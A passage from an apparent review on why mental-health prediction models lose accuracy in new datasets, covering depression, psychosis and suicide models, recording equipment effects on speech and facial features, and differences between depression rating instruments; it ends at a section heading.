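In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with the same algorithm. They studied 3,021 people with a present or past diagnosis of depression, in ten European samples ranging from hospital inpatients to a general population survey. They first trained an elastic net on 366 inpatients from research studies in Münster. The model used 76 variables, and its predictions correlated with patients' scores on a depression questionnaire (r = 0.57).

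The team then kept only the five most important variables: a clinician's rating of overall functioning, neuroticism, extraversion, emotional abuse in childhood, and somatisation (bodily complaints). They trained a new model on these and tested it on the nine other samples, converting scores from the different questionnaires to a common percentage scale. The correlation was 0.60 overall, ranging from 0.48 in the general population to 0.73 among routine inpatients at the Münster hospital, the sample closest to the training data.

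The small number of variables must have helped. Richter's final model had 73 training patients for each variable, compared with between 0.5 and 2.2 for the single-trial models in Chekroud's study.

But the task was also much easier. Richter's model estimates how depressed people are when they supply the data, and some of its inputs measure nearly the same thing. Neuroticism questionnaires typically include questions about worry and low mood, and clinicians consider symptoms when they rate overall functioning. The team reports that the approach still generalised well without those two variables, but somatisation, another input, also overlaps with depression.

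According to the published table of samples, one of the outpatient clinics had data on somatisation but not on the other four variables. The team filled the gaps with the median from the training data, so the predictions there could vary only with somatisation. The reported r of 0.50 is therefore just the correlation between two symptom questionnaires, which is likely to be similar in most clinics.

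The paper also converts its correlations into accuracies with the formula 50 + 50r, so an r of 0.60 becomes 80%. This overstates how well the model would sort patients. If predictions and scores both follow a bell curve and a clinic splits each at its median, the share of patients who fall in the same half of both is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 70% for r = 0.60.

Like AUROC, correlation does not measure calibration, so r would be the same if every prediction were 20 points too high. Calibration matters here because the training patients averaged 40% of the maximum depression score, while the general population sample averaged 26%. Three of the five variables were missing in the general population sample, so the model filled them in with typical values for inpatients, which probably made its estimates too high.

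### From present severity to later outcomes

Five of the external samples also included depression scores from after treatment. The same model's predictions, based on data from before treatment, had a correlation of 0.50 with these later scores, ranging from 0.20 to 0.54 in individual samples. This is limited evidence that the model can predict who will improve, because people who are more depressed before treatment tend to be more depressed afterwards. Suppose that severity before and after treatment has a correlation of 0.7. A model with an r of 0.60 for severity before treatment would then have an r of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for severity afterwards, even if it contained no information about who would improve.

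Calibration would also fail, and this would not be visible in r. At the clinic that had only somatisation data, the average score fell from 38% of the maximum to 15% during treatment. If predictions made from pre-treatment data were right on average at the start, they would be about 23 percentage points too high afterwards.

Richter's team also trained models to find patients who were severely depressed both before and after treatment, leaving out one site at a time. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. One of the two conditions is known before treatment begins, so anyone who starts below the severe range can be ruled out. If 35 of 100 patients are severely depressed at the start and 12 of them stay that way, flagging all 35 gives a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 65/88 = 0.74 and a balanced accuracy of 0.87, without any prediction about treatment. Richter's team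 says the model should not be mistaken for a ready-made clinical tool.

Chekroud's and Richter's studies differ in illness, number of variables and outcome. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether the outcome matters, because it kept the patients and the 91 variables the same and changed only what the model had to predict. The data came from two antipsychotic trials, CATIE (594 people with established schizophrenia) and EUFEST (323 Europeans in a first episode). The researchers trained a model on each trial and tested it on the other. The outcomes were measured at three months.

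| Outcome | CATIE model on CATIE | CATIE model on EUFEST | EUFEST model on EUFEST | EUFEST model on CATIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total PANSS score (r) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Percentage change in PANSS (r) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 25% fall in PANSS | weak | failed | weak | failed |

Models for the two outcomes that describe a level of symptoms transferred to other datasets, while models for the two that describe a change barely transferred or failed to. The models for change already predicted poorly on the data they were developed on, so they had little predictive ability to transfer.

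The EUFEST model's better correlation on CATIE fits the same explanation. Patients in CATIE improved by 14% on average, against 53% in EUFEST, so their starting scores predicted their later scores better. Within CATIE, the severity model's correlation was about 0.65 among patients whose symptoms hardly changed, 0.42 among those who improved by at least 20%, and 0.13 among those who worsened by at least 20%.

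Coutts and colleagues argue that the remission model uses more than present severity. They divided the CATIE patients into four groups by severity at the start. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.60 to 0.62 in the two middle groups and 0.50 to 0.57 in the mildest and most severe groups. They reason that a model relying on severity alone should have done best at the extremes. But such a model would give nearly everyone in an extreme group the same prediction, so its balanced accuracy there would be close to 0.5, which is roughly what they found. The higher scores in the middle groups may reflect some information beyond severity. All four scores are well below the model's overall 0.69, so differences in severity between the groups account for a good part of its overall accuracy.

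Calibration got worse for one of the two remission models, the CATIE model, when it was tested on EUFEST. At three months, 31% of the CATIE patients were in remission, compared with 68% in EUFEST, so the model overestimated the risk of non-remission in EUFEST. Its average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew from 0.16 to 0.23. The team cites 0.1 as the usual limit for good calibration.

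### Who develops psychosis, and how patients fare later

Predicting the onset of psychosis is harder, because none of the people have the illness at the start. Smucny, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, studied young people at high risk in two successive North American cohorts. They trained models on 598 people from the later cohort, NAPLS-3, of whom 62 developed psychosis, and tested them on 596 from the earlier one, NAPLS-2, of whom 84 did. In the team's previous study, which used NAPLS-3 alone, a random forest had 90% accuracy and 79% sensitivity. On NAPLS-2, sensitivity fell to 41% and accuracy to 77%, which is lower than the 86% accuracy of predicting that nobody would develop psychosis.

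The drop depended heavily on the algorithm.

| Algorithm | AUROC within NAPLS-3 | AUROC on NAPLS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Decision tree | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours (KStar) | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Smucny and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted NAPLS-3, and they note that most of the predictors had different average levels in the two cohorts. There may be a more specific problem, because the published scores imply that about 35% of the test group developed psychosis, compared with only 10% of the NAPLS-3 cohort. This share, p, can be calculated from accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. The random forest's accuracy of 0.90, sensitivity of 0.79 and specificity of 0.96 give p = 0.35, and the other algorithms in the table give about the same.

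The earlier test data may have come from a selected group or included artificial cases. In the new study, the team balanced the training data by blending similar real cases to create extra ones. If the earlier study did this before splitting the data, some test cases were blends of people in the training set. That leakage would help nearest neighbours and decision trees most and logistic regression least, which matches the table. This is an inference from the scores, but it would mean that leakage had inflated the 0.96 considerably. The two simplest algorithms performed almost as well on the new data as on the old, though their scores were modest.

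Models of later symptoms and functioning have given mixed results. In *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis*, de Nijs, Burger and colleagues (2021) followed 523 Dutch patients and predicted remission and global functioning with balanced accuracies of 62% to 68%. When they left out one of four sites at a time, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on average, but scores for single sites ranged from 53% to 70%. The four sites belonged to one study with one protocol, although reviews sometimes cite the result as external validation.

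A useful baseline for these models is to predict that every patient will keep their present status. In the Dutch study, 49% of patients were in remission at the start and 37% at three years, and 65% had the same status both times. This means about 25.5% were in remission on both occasions and 39.5% on neither. For remission at three years, the baseline would have had a sensitivity of 0.69, a specificity of 0.63 and a balanced accuracy of about 66%, compared with 62% and 64% for the models. For functioning at six years, the same calculation gives about 64%, and the models did better, at 67% to 68%. These comparisons are only approximate because they use rounded percentages, and de Nijs and colleagues report that their models clearly beat one built on the global functioning score alone.

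*Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a review by Mok, Cheng and Chu (2025), describes a much larger drop for a model by Walter and others that predicted social functioning from cognitive tests. Balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% among the 70 patients in the training cohort to 59.3% in a separate sample of 54 patients from a trial of social cognition training. Some of the trial patients received a treatment meant to change the outcome the model predicted. With 54 people, the 59.3% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias because of missing outcomes. The review also reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 for models of one-year outcomes in 1,027 people with first-episode psychosis. Predictions of a return to work or study held up better in new data than predictions of quality of life.

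### Suicide risk and response to antidepressants

Health records are an obvious source of data for predicting suicide. In the United States, 83% of people who die by suicide received health care in the year before their death, but half had no mental health diagnosis, according to *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026).

Researchers have tested some of these models in other countries. OxSATS, which estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm, was built on linked national registers in Sweden. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (2026) tested it in England, where health care staff had collected the data by questionnaire and one predictor was missing. The c-index, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time, was 0.73, compared with 0.77 in Sweden. The English c-index was similar over three years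 and changed little with the episode of self-harm the researchers counted from.

A 2025 systematic review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, singles out two other sets of models for good ranking and calibration in external validation. OxMIS predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness, and the Simon models predict suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of a medical visit.

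In these results, the models rank people by suicide risk fairly well in new places, even though suicide is a future event. This is evidence against the idea that only present states can be predicted across datasets. One likely reason is that a death is a more reliable label than a change on a rating scale, which contains the errors of two ratings. National registers and large health systems also supply far more training data than a drug trial.

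Evidence on antidepressants is thinner. Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, predicted response to sertraline and escitalopram in two trials with 363 patients. Their best models combined clinical data with a brain-scan measure of how activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate varies with activity elsewhere in the brain. The models transferred substantially between the trials, and the scans improved the predictions. But two trials are equivalent to only one of Chekroud's pairs, tested in both directions, and the result describes the best-performing models, whereas a clinic would have to choose a model before knowing which performed best. Most other work has not been tested across trials. *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder*, a 2026 review, covers seven studies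 of treatment outcome, most with encouraging results from internal validation. One, with 188 patients, reached an AUROC of 0.71 but had no external test.

Models that predict present severity have therefore transferred best, partly because their inputs resemble the label. Models that predict later severity or remission have transferred modestly, and a clinician could get much of that accuracy from how ill the patient is today. Models of suicide risk have kept most of their ability to rank people. The most important question when choosing a treatment is which patients will improve on it. For that question, the schizophrenia trials have produced no model that transfers well, and the depression trials have produced one promising pair.

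## Differences in recording equipment and task

Chekroud's and Richter's models used ratings and questionnaire answers, whereas models that analyse speech or video depend on recordings. Research teams rarely use the same recording equipment or give participants the same task. Either difference can change the features extracted from a person's recording even when their health hasn't changed.

### How sound equipment enters the features

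A spectrum gives the strength of a sound at each frequency f. For a recorded voice it is roughly

Y(f) = S(f) · R(f) · M(f) + N(f)

where S is the voice as it leaves the lips, R is the effect of the path to the microphone, M is the microphone's sensitivity at each frequency and N is background noise. If the noise is negligible, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log|Y| = log|S| + log|R| + log|M|

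Many depression models use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the log energies in a set of frequency bands, so a microphone that boosts high frequencies shifts it by about the same amount for every speaker. This is the shift d in the earlier logistic regression example, where it put everyone on one side of the threshold without changing their ranking.

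The effect of noise is less predictable. Noise masks the quietest parts of the spectrum first, so it distorts a soft voice more than a loud one. If depressed people in a corpus speak more softly, noise changes their features most, and the model may also rank people less accurately.

Direct sound loses 6 decibels each time the distance between the mouth and the microphone doubles. A tablet 45 cm from the mouth receives about 25 decibels less direct sound than a headset microphone at 2.5 cm, while the echoes from the walls stay about as loud. For *TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers* (2020), researchers played 1,000 utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them from 15 to 30 cm away. Energy features changed with distance, but pitch and spectral features stayed fairly consistent.

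*RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) describes how late echoes blur the timing of speech. In a room where sound takes 0.6 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, it fades by only 20 decibels in the first 0.2 seconds, so software may not recognise a short pause as silence.

A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. DAIC-WOZ, sampled at 16 kHz, therefore has nothing above 8 kHz, whereas MODMA, at 44.1 kHz, reaches 22 kHz. Codecs, the programs that compress audio, discard more. The older mobile phone codec keeps only 200 to 3,400 Hz. According to *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance*, video-call codecs can also change the bandwidth and bit rate as the network changes. Both may therefore vary within a single interview.

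### One measurement through a change of microphone

Shimmer measures how much the loudness of a voice varies from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. It is the average difference in height between neighbouring peaks in the sound wave, divided by the average peak height. Suppose four peaks have heights of 100, 102, 99 and 101. The differences are 2, 3 and 2, so shimmer is 2.3%. If a codec's rounding changes the peaks to 100, 106, 97 and 103, shimmer rises to 6.9%, although the pitch is the same and the voice is hardly any louder.

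In *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, Özel (2025) recorded 45 men with healthy voices holding an "ah" in a soundproof room, using a stage microphone and an iPhone side by side, then sent the iPhone recording as a WhatsApp voice message. Average shimmer was 2.64% in the microphone recording and 6.19% in the WhatsApp message. The usual limit for a healthy voice is 3%. If the values follow a bell curve, about a third of the men exceeded that limit in the microphone recording and nearly all did in the WhatsApp message. Average pitch barely changed, from 126.7 Hz in the microphone recording to 126.5 Hz in the message.

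That comparison changed both the microphone and the codec. Ireland, Knuepffer and McBride (2015), in *Adaptive Multi-Rate Compression Effects on Vowel Analysis*, isolated the codec by compressing existing recordings of 139 people. The older phone codec raised shimmer in men by an average of 25% at 10.2 kilobits per second and 68% at its lowest rate. Those increases would raise Özel's 2.64% to 3.3% and 4.4%. WhatsApp encodes sound differently, so the two studies can't be combined exactly, but a codec alone can evidently push a healthy voice over the limit. The older codec also underestimated the resonances of the vocal tract by around 30% in women. The newer wideband codec almost eliminated errors in the resonances, but shimmer was still 32% too high in men at its best setting.

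This matters for depression because shimmer, jitter (the same kind of variation in pitch) and breathiness can all rise when a person is depressed. *Speech Features for Depression Detection* (Sahu and Espy-Wilson, 2016) found this in six people recorded both in and out of depression. A model that learned to detect depression from these features in studio recordings could mistake the higher shimmer of a phone recording for a sign of depression. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* also found higher shimmer on smartphones, but suggests that such measures may still be useful for following one person over time.

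A measurement that shifts between recording devices can still rank people correctly. Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, played 24 voices through a dummy head and re-recorded them on phones, tablets and headsets, in a quiet booth and with noise from three clinic rooms. The balance between low and high frequencies differed a lot between devices, but the values usually correlated above 0.9 with those from a laboratory microphone. However, the voices ranged from healthy to severely hoarse, and such a wide range makes high correlations easier to get. Differences due to depression are probably much smaller, and the devices might not preserve them as well.

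The software affected the pitch measurements as much as the device did. For one of the two test sentences, a standard pitch tracker's results had an average correlation of 0.95 with those from the laboratory microphone, compared with 0.25 for another method. With a tablet at 45 cm in one of the noisy rooms, the second method gave 15 of the 24 voices a pitch near 450 Hz, the top of its search range.

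### Models on degraded recordings

*Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech* (Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg, 2016) added noise and echo to the German competition recordings that Mitra's team had used for its cross-corpus test a year earlier. Models using standard MFCCs did much worse when the training and test conditions differed. Performance fell much less with features designed to resist noise.

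Many speech models are now self-supervised: they first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, which might be expected to prepare them for all sorts of recordings. Dumpala, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training for Speech-based Depression Detection*, tested this on 559 people who had each talked for about ten minutes about recent weeks. They trained on clean speech from 417 people and tested on the other 142, first with clean speech and then with one of seven kinds of degradation. The speech was only about three times as powerful as the noise. The table gives macro-F1. Its last column is a recalculated average of the seven degraded conditions, because the published average includes clean speech.

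| Model | Clean | Traffic | Echo | Many voices | Average, seven degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 hand-made features (eGeMAPS) | 0.635 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.332 | 0.415 |
| WavLM | 0.709 | 0.572 | 0.507 | 0.383 | 0.502 |
| AudioMAE | 0.694 | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.359 | 0.487 |
| AudioMAE, adjusted to each recording | 0.714 | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.473 | 0.577 |

Self-supervised models therefore score higher both with and without degradation, but degradation still lowers their scores. About half the test group was depressed, so random guessing would score about 0.5, and WavLM's average under degradation is no better. With many voices in the background, the model built on hand-made features labelled everyone healthy, which gives exactly its score of 0.332. WavLM mostly erred in the same direction. Its F1 for healthy people fell from 0.73 to an average of 0.64, and its F1 for depressed people from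 0.69 to 0.36. Higher shimmer should have pushed predictions towards "depressed", so the direction of an error is hard to predict from one feature. The paper reports no AUROC, so the models may have kept some ability to rank depressed people above healthy ones.

The last row shows test-time training. Before each prediction, the model hides most of the recording's spectrum, tries to reconstruct the hidden parts from the rest, and adjusts its weights to do this better. It repeats this 20 times, makes its prediction and discards the adjustments. The method needs no labels and recovered roughly two-fifths of the performance AudioMAE had lost.

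Dumpala's team also tested across corpora. WavLM scored 0.415 on DAIC-WOZ when trained on the team's own data, against 0.667 when trained on DAIC-WOZ. Calling everyone healthy would score about 0.41. On the team's data, WavLM scored 0.448 when trained on DAIC-WOZ, against 0.709 when trained on the team's data. AudioMAE with test-time training scored 0.487 and 0.568 across corpora, still well below the 0.659 and 0.714 it scored when trained and tested on the same corpus. WavLM's losses, around 0.25, are only slightly larger than the average loss from noise and echo alone. But DAIC-WOZ is a fairly clean corpus, and the two corpora also differ in task and labelling instrument, so equipment can't be assumed to explain the loss. Training on women and testing on men within one corpus caused a similar drop, with WavLM scoring 0.473, against 0.731 when trained on men.

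Models seem to cope better with varied recording conditions when their training data include that variety. Huang, Epps and colleagues (2018), in *Depression Detection from Short Utterances via Diverse Smartphones in Natural Environmental Conditions*, used recordings from 887 people on many kinds of phone. By keeping only segments that were very clearly speech and normalising the features, they matched or beat F1 scores from long, clean recordings. *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (2024) reports AUROCs that stayed stable across most groups of users and sessions, with a few exceptions for the acoustic model. These results apply to the kinds of device in the data, so a clinic with a different setup still has to test the model on its own recordings.

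### Cameras and phone sensors

Video models depend on face-tracking software, which is sensitive to lighting and camera position. In poor light, a camera keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs movement, or amplifies the signal, which adds grain. The software then locates the eyelids and lips less accurately. A camera below the face makes someone looking straight ahead appear to be looking up.

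Frame rate affects any feature that measures change between frames. A head turning at 30 degrees per second moves 1 degree between frames at 30 frames per second, and 2 degrees at 15 frames per second. For a model trained at the higher rate, the same movement recorded at the lower rate would therefore register as twice as fast.

The recording setup can affect the 882 facial features in Sadeghi's study. Sadeghi and colleagues computed 18 statistics for each of 49 outputs of the tracking software, and eight of the 18 describe differences between frames. Four of the outputs describe the head's position relative to the camera, and another is the software's confidence in its tracking, which a model can use as if it were a facial movement.

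On phones, the operating system decides when an app may run. One phone may log location every few minutes while another suspends the app to save battery. If researchers treat missing readings as no movement, the second phone's owner seems to stay at home all day, which looks like social withdrawal. Removing people with gaps in their data can also bias the results, because low mood can lead people to skip recordings or forget to charge their phones. A useful check is to test how well the model performs using only the phone type and the pattern of missing data.

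### What the person is doing

When everyone reads the same text aloud, differences in the sound come from the speaker and the recording channel. An interview adds word choice, hesitation and replies, which the interviewer's prompts influence. Someone silently watching a screen provides no speech, but none of their facial movements come from talking.

Early work on the German competition data showed that results depend on the speaking task. Mitra and Shriberg (2015), in *Effects of feature type, learning algorithm and speaking style for depression detection*, got lower errors from spontaneous speech than from reading, and the usefulness of each type of feature varied with the task. In their cross-corpus study, Mitra and colleagues found that the best features and models differed between read and spontaneous speech in both the German and the American data. Noise and echo also seemed to affect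 spontaneous speech less. The strength of the emotion a task evokes may matter too. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reports that the intensity of emotion in speech matters more for detecting depression than whether the emotion is pleasant.

### Faces in a German trial and an American interview

Sadeghi's team makes the strongest claim about task, arguing that whether a facial model transfers between two datasets depends mainly on how similar their tasks are. Their German trial tested a smartphone-based training for depression, and 251 of its 256 participants had usable video. Everyone first watched a phone screen that alternated between emotional words and videos of themselves. After a task that lowered their mood, they trained on negative and then on positive statements. The trial randomly assigned them to argue against negative thoughts aloud, make facial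 expressions to counter them, do both, or match shapes as a sham training.

The researchers trained models on parts of this trial and tested them on E-DAIC's official test set, and did the reverse. For severity they predicted PHQ-8 scores and measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC),

CCC = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

where r is the ordinary correlation and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the predicted and true scores. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. For classification they used AUROC. The table gives results for models trained on all German participants, or on E-DAIC's training and development sets.

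| German task and group | CCC, German to E-DAIC | CCC, E-DAIC to German | AUROC, German to E-DAIC | AUROC, E-DAIC to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, expression group | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Watching, sham group | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Watching, all groups | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Positive statements, expression group | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Negative statements, combined group | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
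| Negative statements, arguing group | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Negative statements, sham group | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

E-DAIC's own baselines were a CCC of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.58. The best fixed-split baselines within the German trial were a CCC of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.78, both from the group arguing against negative statements.

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that models trained on passive watching transfer best, because it resembles the moments in an interview when people listen. They also conclude that a yes-or-no diagnosis transfers better than a severity score.

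The comparison between diagnosis and severity is uneven, because CCC penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall and AUROC doesn't. If a model's predictions were exactly 5 points too high for everyone, and scores had a standard deviation of 5, its CCC would be 0.67, but its AUROC could still be 1. German participants averaged about 10 on the PHQ-8 and E-DAIC participants about 7, so an offset of this kind is likely when a model trained on one dataset is tested on the other. The classifiers also show signs of an offset. Across both ways of labelling the German participants and both training-set sizes, five of the 28 tests of German-trained classifiers on E-DAIC had a macro-F1 of 0.23, the score a classifier would get by calling everyone depressed.

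### Was it the task?

The best evidence for the claim about task is the AUROC of 0.70 from watching, which the team got only by training on all the German participants. When they trained on 80% of them, the best score was 0.65, from people arguing aloud against negative statements. In severity prediction from German data to E-DAIC, watching was the second-worst option, and three of the four active tasks beat E-DAIC's own baseline. The paper suggests that arguing aloud also resembles an interview, but calls this explanation speculative. If both watching silently and arguing aloud count as similar to an interview, the theory rules out very little. To test it, the researchers would need to rate how similar each task is to an interview before seeing the scores.

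The trial also contains an accidental test of how much the scores vary by chance. During the watching phase, all the groups were doing the same task because their different training had not yet started. Yet in cross-validation within the trial, the best CCC for PHQ-8 scores was 0.31 in the expression group, 0.28 in the sham group, 0.17 in the combined group and 0.00 in the arguing group. Pooling everyone gave 0.04. The paper attributes such drops to mixing different tasks, but that cannot explain a drop when the task was the same. Differences of 0.3 can evidently arise from who happens to be in a group of about 60, and most of the differences that the paper attributes to task are smaller.

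The results of testing the E-DAIC models on the German trial are even less certain, because each single-group test set had 13 people or fewer. With six depressed and seven healthy people, a model guessing at random would score an AUROC between about 0.17 and 0.83 in 95% of tests. The models scored 0.88 and 0.79 on two groups watching the screen, but 0.57 on the larger test set that pooled all four groups.

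Models trained on the German data probably transfer to E-DAIC to some extent. All 28 AUROCs were above 0.5, averaging about 0.63 for models trained on all the German participants and 0.58 for those trained on 80% of them. The tests share the same 56 people, so they are weaker evidence than 28 independent successes would be. They also provide little evidence about the effect of task, because active and passive phases both contributed.

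Language, culture and camera changed along with the task, and people in the two countries may differ in how openly they show emotion. The camera is especially suspect because gaze features were the most important in the best models in both directions. The model with the AUROC of 0.70 relied most on average horizontal gaze, which depends on where the camera is relative to whatever the person is looking at. The team could isolate the effect of the task by training on one phase of the German trial and testing on another, with different people in each, because the room, language and diagnosis would stay the same.

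### Checks before a transfer

If the raw recordings are available, researchers should process both corpora with the same software version, at the lower of the two sampling or frame rates, and retrain the model before testing it. Sadeghi's team ran the tracker on the German videos and discarded low-confidence frames, but had to use E-DAIC's features as supplied. Evening out the volume isn't enough. When Jouaiti and Ma did this for a corpus of people with and without slurred speech, a classifier still scored 0.92 from the silent parts of the recordings. That score is imprecise because the corpus has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set, but it showed no sign of falling after the volume was evened out.

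Researchers can train a classifier to identify which corpus a recording comes from. They use only healthy people, so that the classifier can't rely on differences in the proportion of ill people. Silences are a good input because they contain no language. Jouaiti and Ma classified recordings of people who stutter by where they had been made, and achieved their best weighted F1, 0.89, using the silences. A high score shows that the corpora differ in the features, though the depression model may not use those differences.

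Comparing the size of the shift with the size of the clinical signal helps show how much the shift matters. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) does this for fake speech detection, dividing the change caused by a codec by the gap between real and fake voices. MP3 and AAC compression changed most features by 1–10% of the gap, and telephone coding by 13–51%. The ratio could be much higher for depression. If depressed people's shimmer were half a percentage point higher than healthy people's, the 3.55-point rise in Özel's study would be about seven times the gap.

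**Re-recorded or simulated channels.** A team can play its test recordings through a loudspeaker into the clinic's device, as Awan's team did, or add measured room echo, noise and compression by computer. *RIR-Mega-Speech* provides speech with known echo for this. The frozen model then scores the same people with the same labels, so any change comes from the channel. *Automatic Quality Control and Enhancement for Voice-Based Remote Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2019) reports that noise and echo shift the average MFCCs and change how they vary together, by an amount related to how severe the degradation is, so several levels are worth testing. Simulation misses some effects, such as people raising their voices in a noisy room.

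Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.80 on the original recordings, 0.77 after re-recording on the clinic's device, and 0.55 on the clinic's own patients. The equipment then explains little of the loss, and the team should look at the task, the labels and the patients. If re-recording alone lowers the AUROC to 0.60, improving the microphone may help more than improving the model.

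## Differences in how illness is measured and labelled

A model's score can fall at a new clinic even when the microphones, interview questions and kinds of patient match those in its training corpus, because the clinic may use a different instrument to decide who is depressed.

### The instruments behind the word "depressed"

| Instrument | Rater | Period covered | Content | Range | Usual cutoff |
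|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | Participant | Past two weeks | Eight of the nine diagnostic symptoms, without suicidal thoughts | 0–24 | 10 |
| PHQ-9 | Participant | Past two weeks | All nine diagnostic symptoms | 0–27 | 10 |
| BDI-II (Beck inventory) | Participant | Past two weeks | 21 items, many about guilt, self-criticism and pessimism | 0–63 | 14 (mild) or 20 (moderate) |
| CES-D | Participant | Past week | 20 items, including loneliness and positive feelings | 0–60 | 16 |
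| HAMD-17 (Hamilton scale) | Clinician | Usually the past week | 17 items, including three on insomnia and several on anxiety and bodily complaints | 0–52 | None agreed |
| SCID | Clinician | An episode of at least two weeks | The diagnostic criteria, with follow-up questions | Yes or no | Five of nine symptoms, with distress or impairment |

The questionnaires produce a total score, whereas the SCID, a diagnostic interview, requires five symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and the clinician has to rule out other causes. A night-shift worker with neither low mood nor loss of interest could still reach 10 on the PHQ-8 by scoring 3 for sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration. This worker would count as depressed in E-DAIC, but not in the German trial that Sadeghi and colleagues used, which relied on the SCID.

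People who behave in opposite ways can also get the same PHQ score, because one item covers both slow movement or speech and unusual restlessness. The Hamilton scale has separate items for slowing and agitation, and clinicians rate them partly from what they see and hear in the interview. The Hamilton items may therefore be easier for a speech model to predict.

In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), Fried measured how much the symptoms covered by seven common depression scales overlap. The scales included the BDI-II, the CES-D and the Hamilton scale, but not the PHQ. For each pair of scales, Fried divided the number of symptoms that appear in both by the number that appear in either. For example, if one scale covers 12 symptoms, another covers 15 and they share 8, the overlap is 8/19 = 0.42. The average overlap across all pairs was 0.36. Of the 52 symptoms, 40% appeared in only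 one scale and 12%, about six, appeared in all seven.

Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, used a language model to sort the items of the same seven scales and found an average overlap of 0.57. They attribute the higher figure mainly to using 20 broader symptom categories instead of 52. For example, if trouble falling asleep and waking in the night both count as insomnia, a scale that includes one matches a scale that includes the other. Six symptoms again appeared in every scale, while feelings of being punished appeared only in the BDI-II and hypochondria only in the Hamilton scale.

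Totals from different depression scales often correlate only moderately, according to *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, although scales with little content in common can still rank people similarly because people with one symptom tend to have others. Even scales with the same content can rate severity differently. *Speaking a More Consistent Language When Discussing Severe Depression* (Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues, 2014) describes three questionnaires built on the same diagnostic criteria that differed markedly in how many depressed outpatients they classed as severe.

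### How a cutoff of 10 compares with a diagnosis

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 100 studies in which 44,503 people had filled in the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks. A cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 when checked against semi-structured interviews such as the SCID, in which clinicians use their own judgement.

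The PHQ-9's measured sensitivity depends on which diagnostic interview it is checked against. Depending on the cutoff, sensitivity was 7 to 24 percentage points lower against fully structured interviews, which an interviewer without clinical training can read from a script, than against semi-structured interviews such as the SCID. Against the MINI, the brief interview behind MODMA's diagnoses, it was 2 to 14 points lower than against semi-structured interviews. Specificity was similar throughout. MINI and SCID diagnoses are therefore not interchangeable labels.

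Where depression is uncommon, the cutoff flags far too many people. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have depression, it would flag 85 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900. The estimated prevalence would be 22% instead of 10%, and 61% of the people flagged would not be depressed. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) found in real data that the cutoff substantially overestimates prevalence, by an amount that varies too much between studies to correct statistically.

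Two instruments can also give similar totals but pick out different people. In a German population survey of 4,483 adults, *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, 2.7% had depression according to the PHQ-9 and 3.9% according to a fully structured interview. Only 1.5% had it according to both. (The researchers scored the PHQ-9 with a rule that imitates a diagnosis, not with the cutoff of 10.)

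Choosing a new cutoff for each corpus is risky. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the best cutoff ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10, across the 100 studies that Negeri's team pooled. Much of that variation is probably due to chance, since half of the studies had 28 or fewer depressed people.

### What a mismatch costs a perfect model

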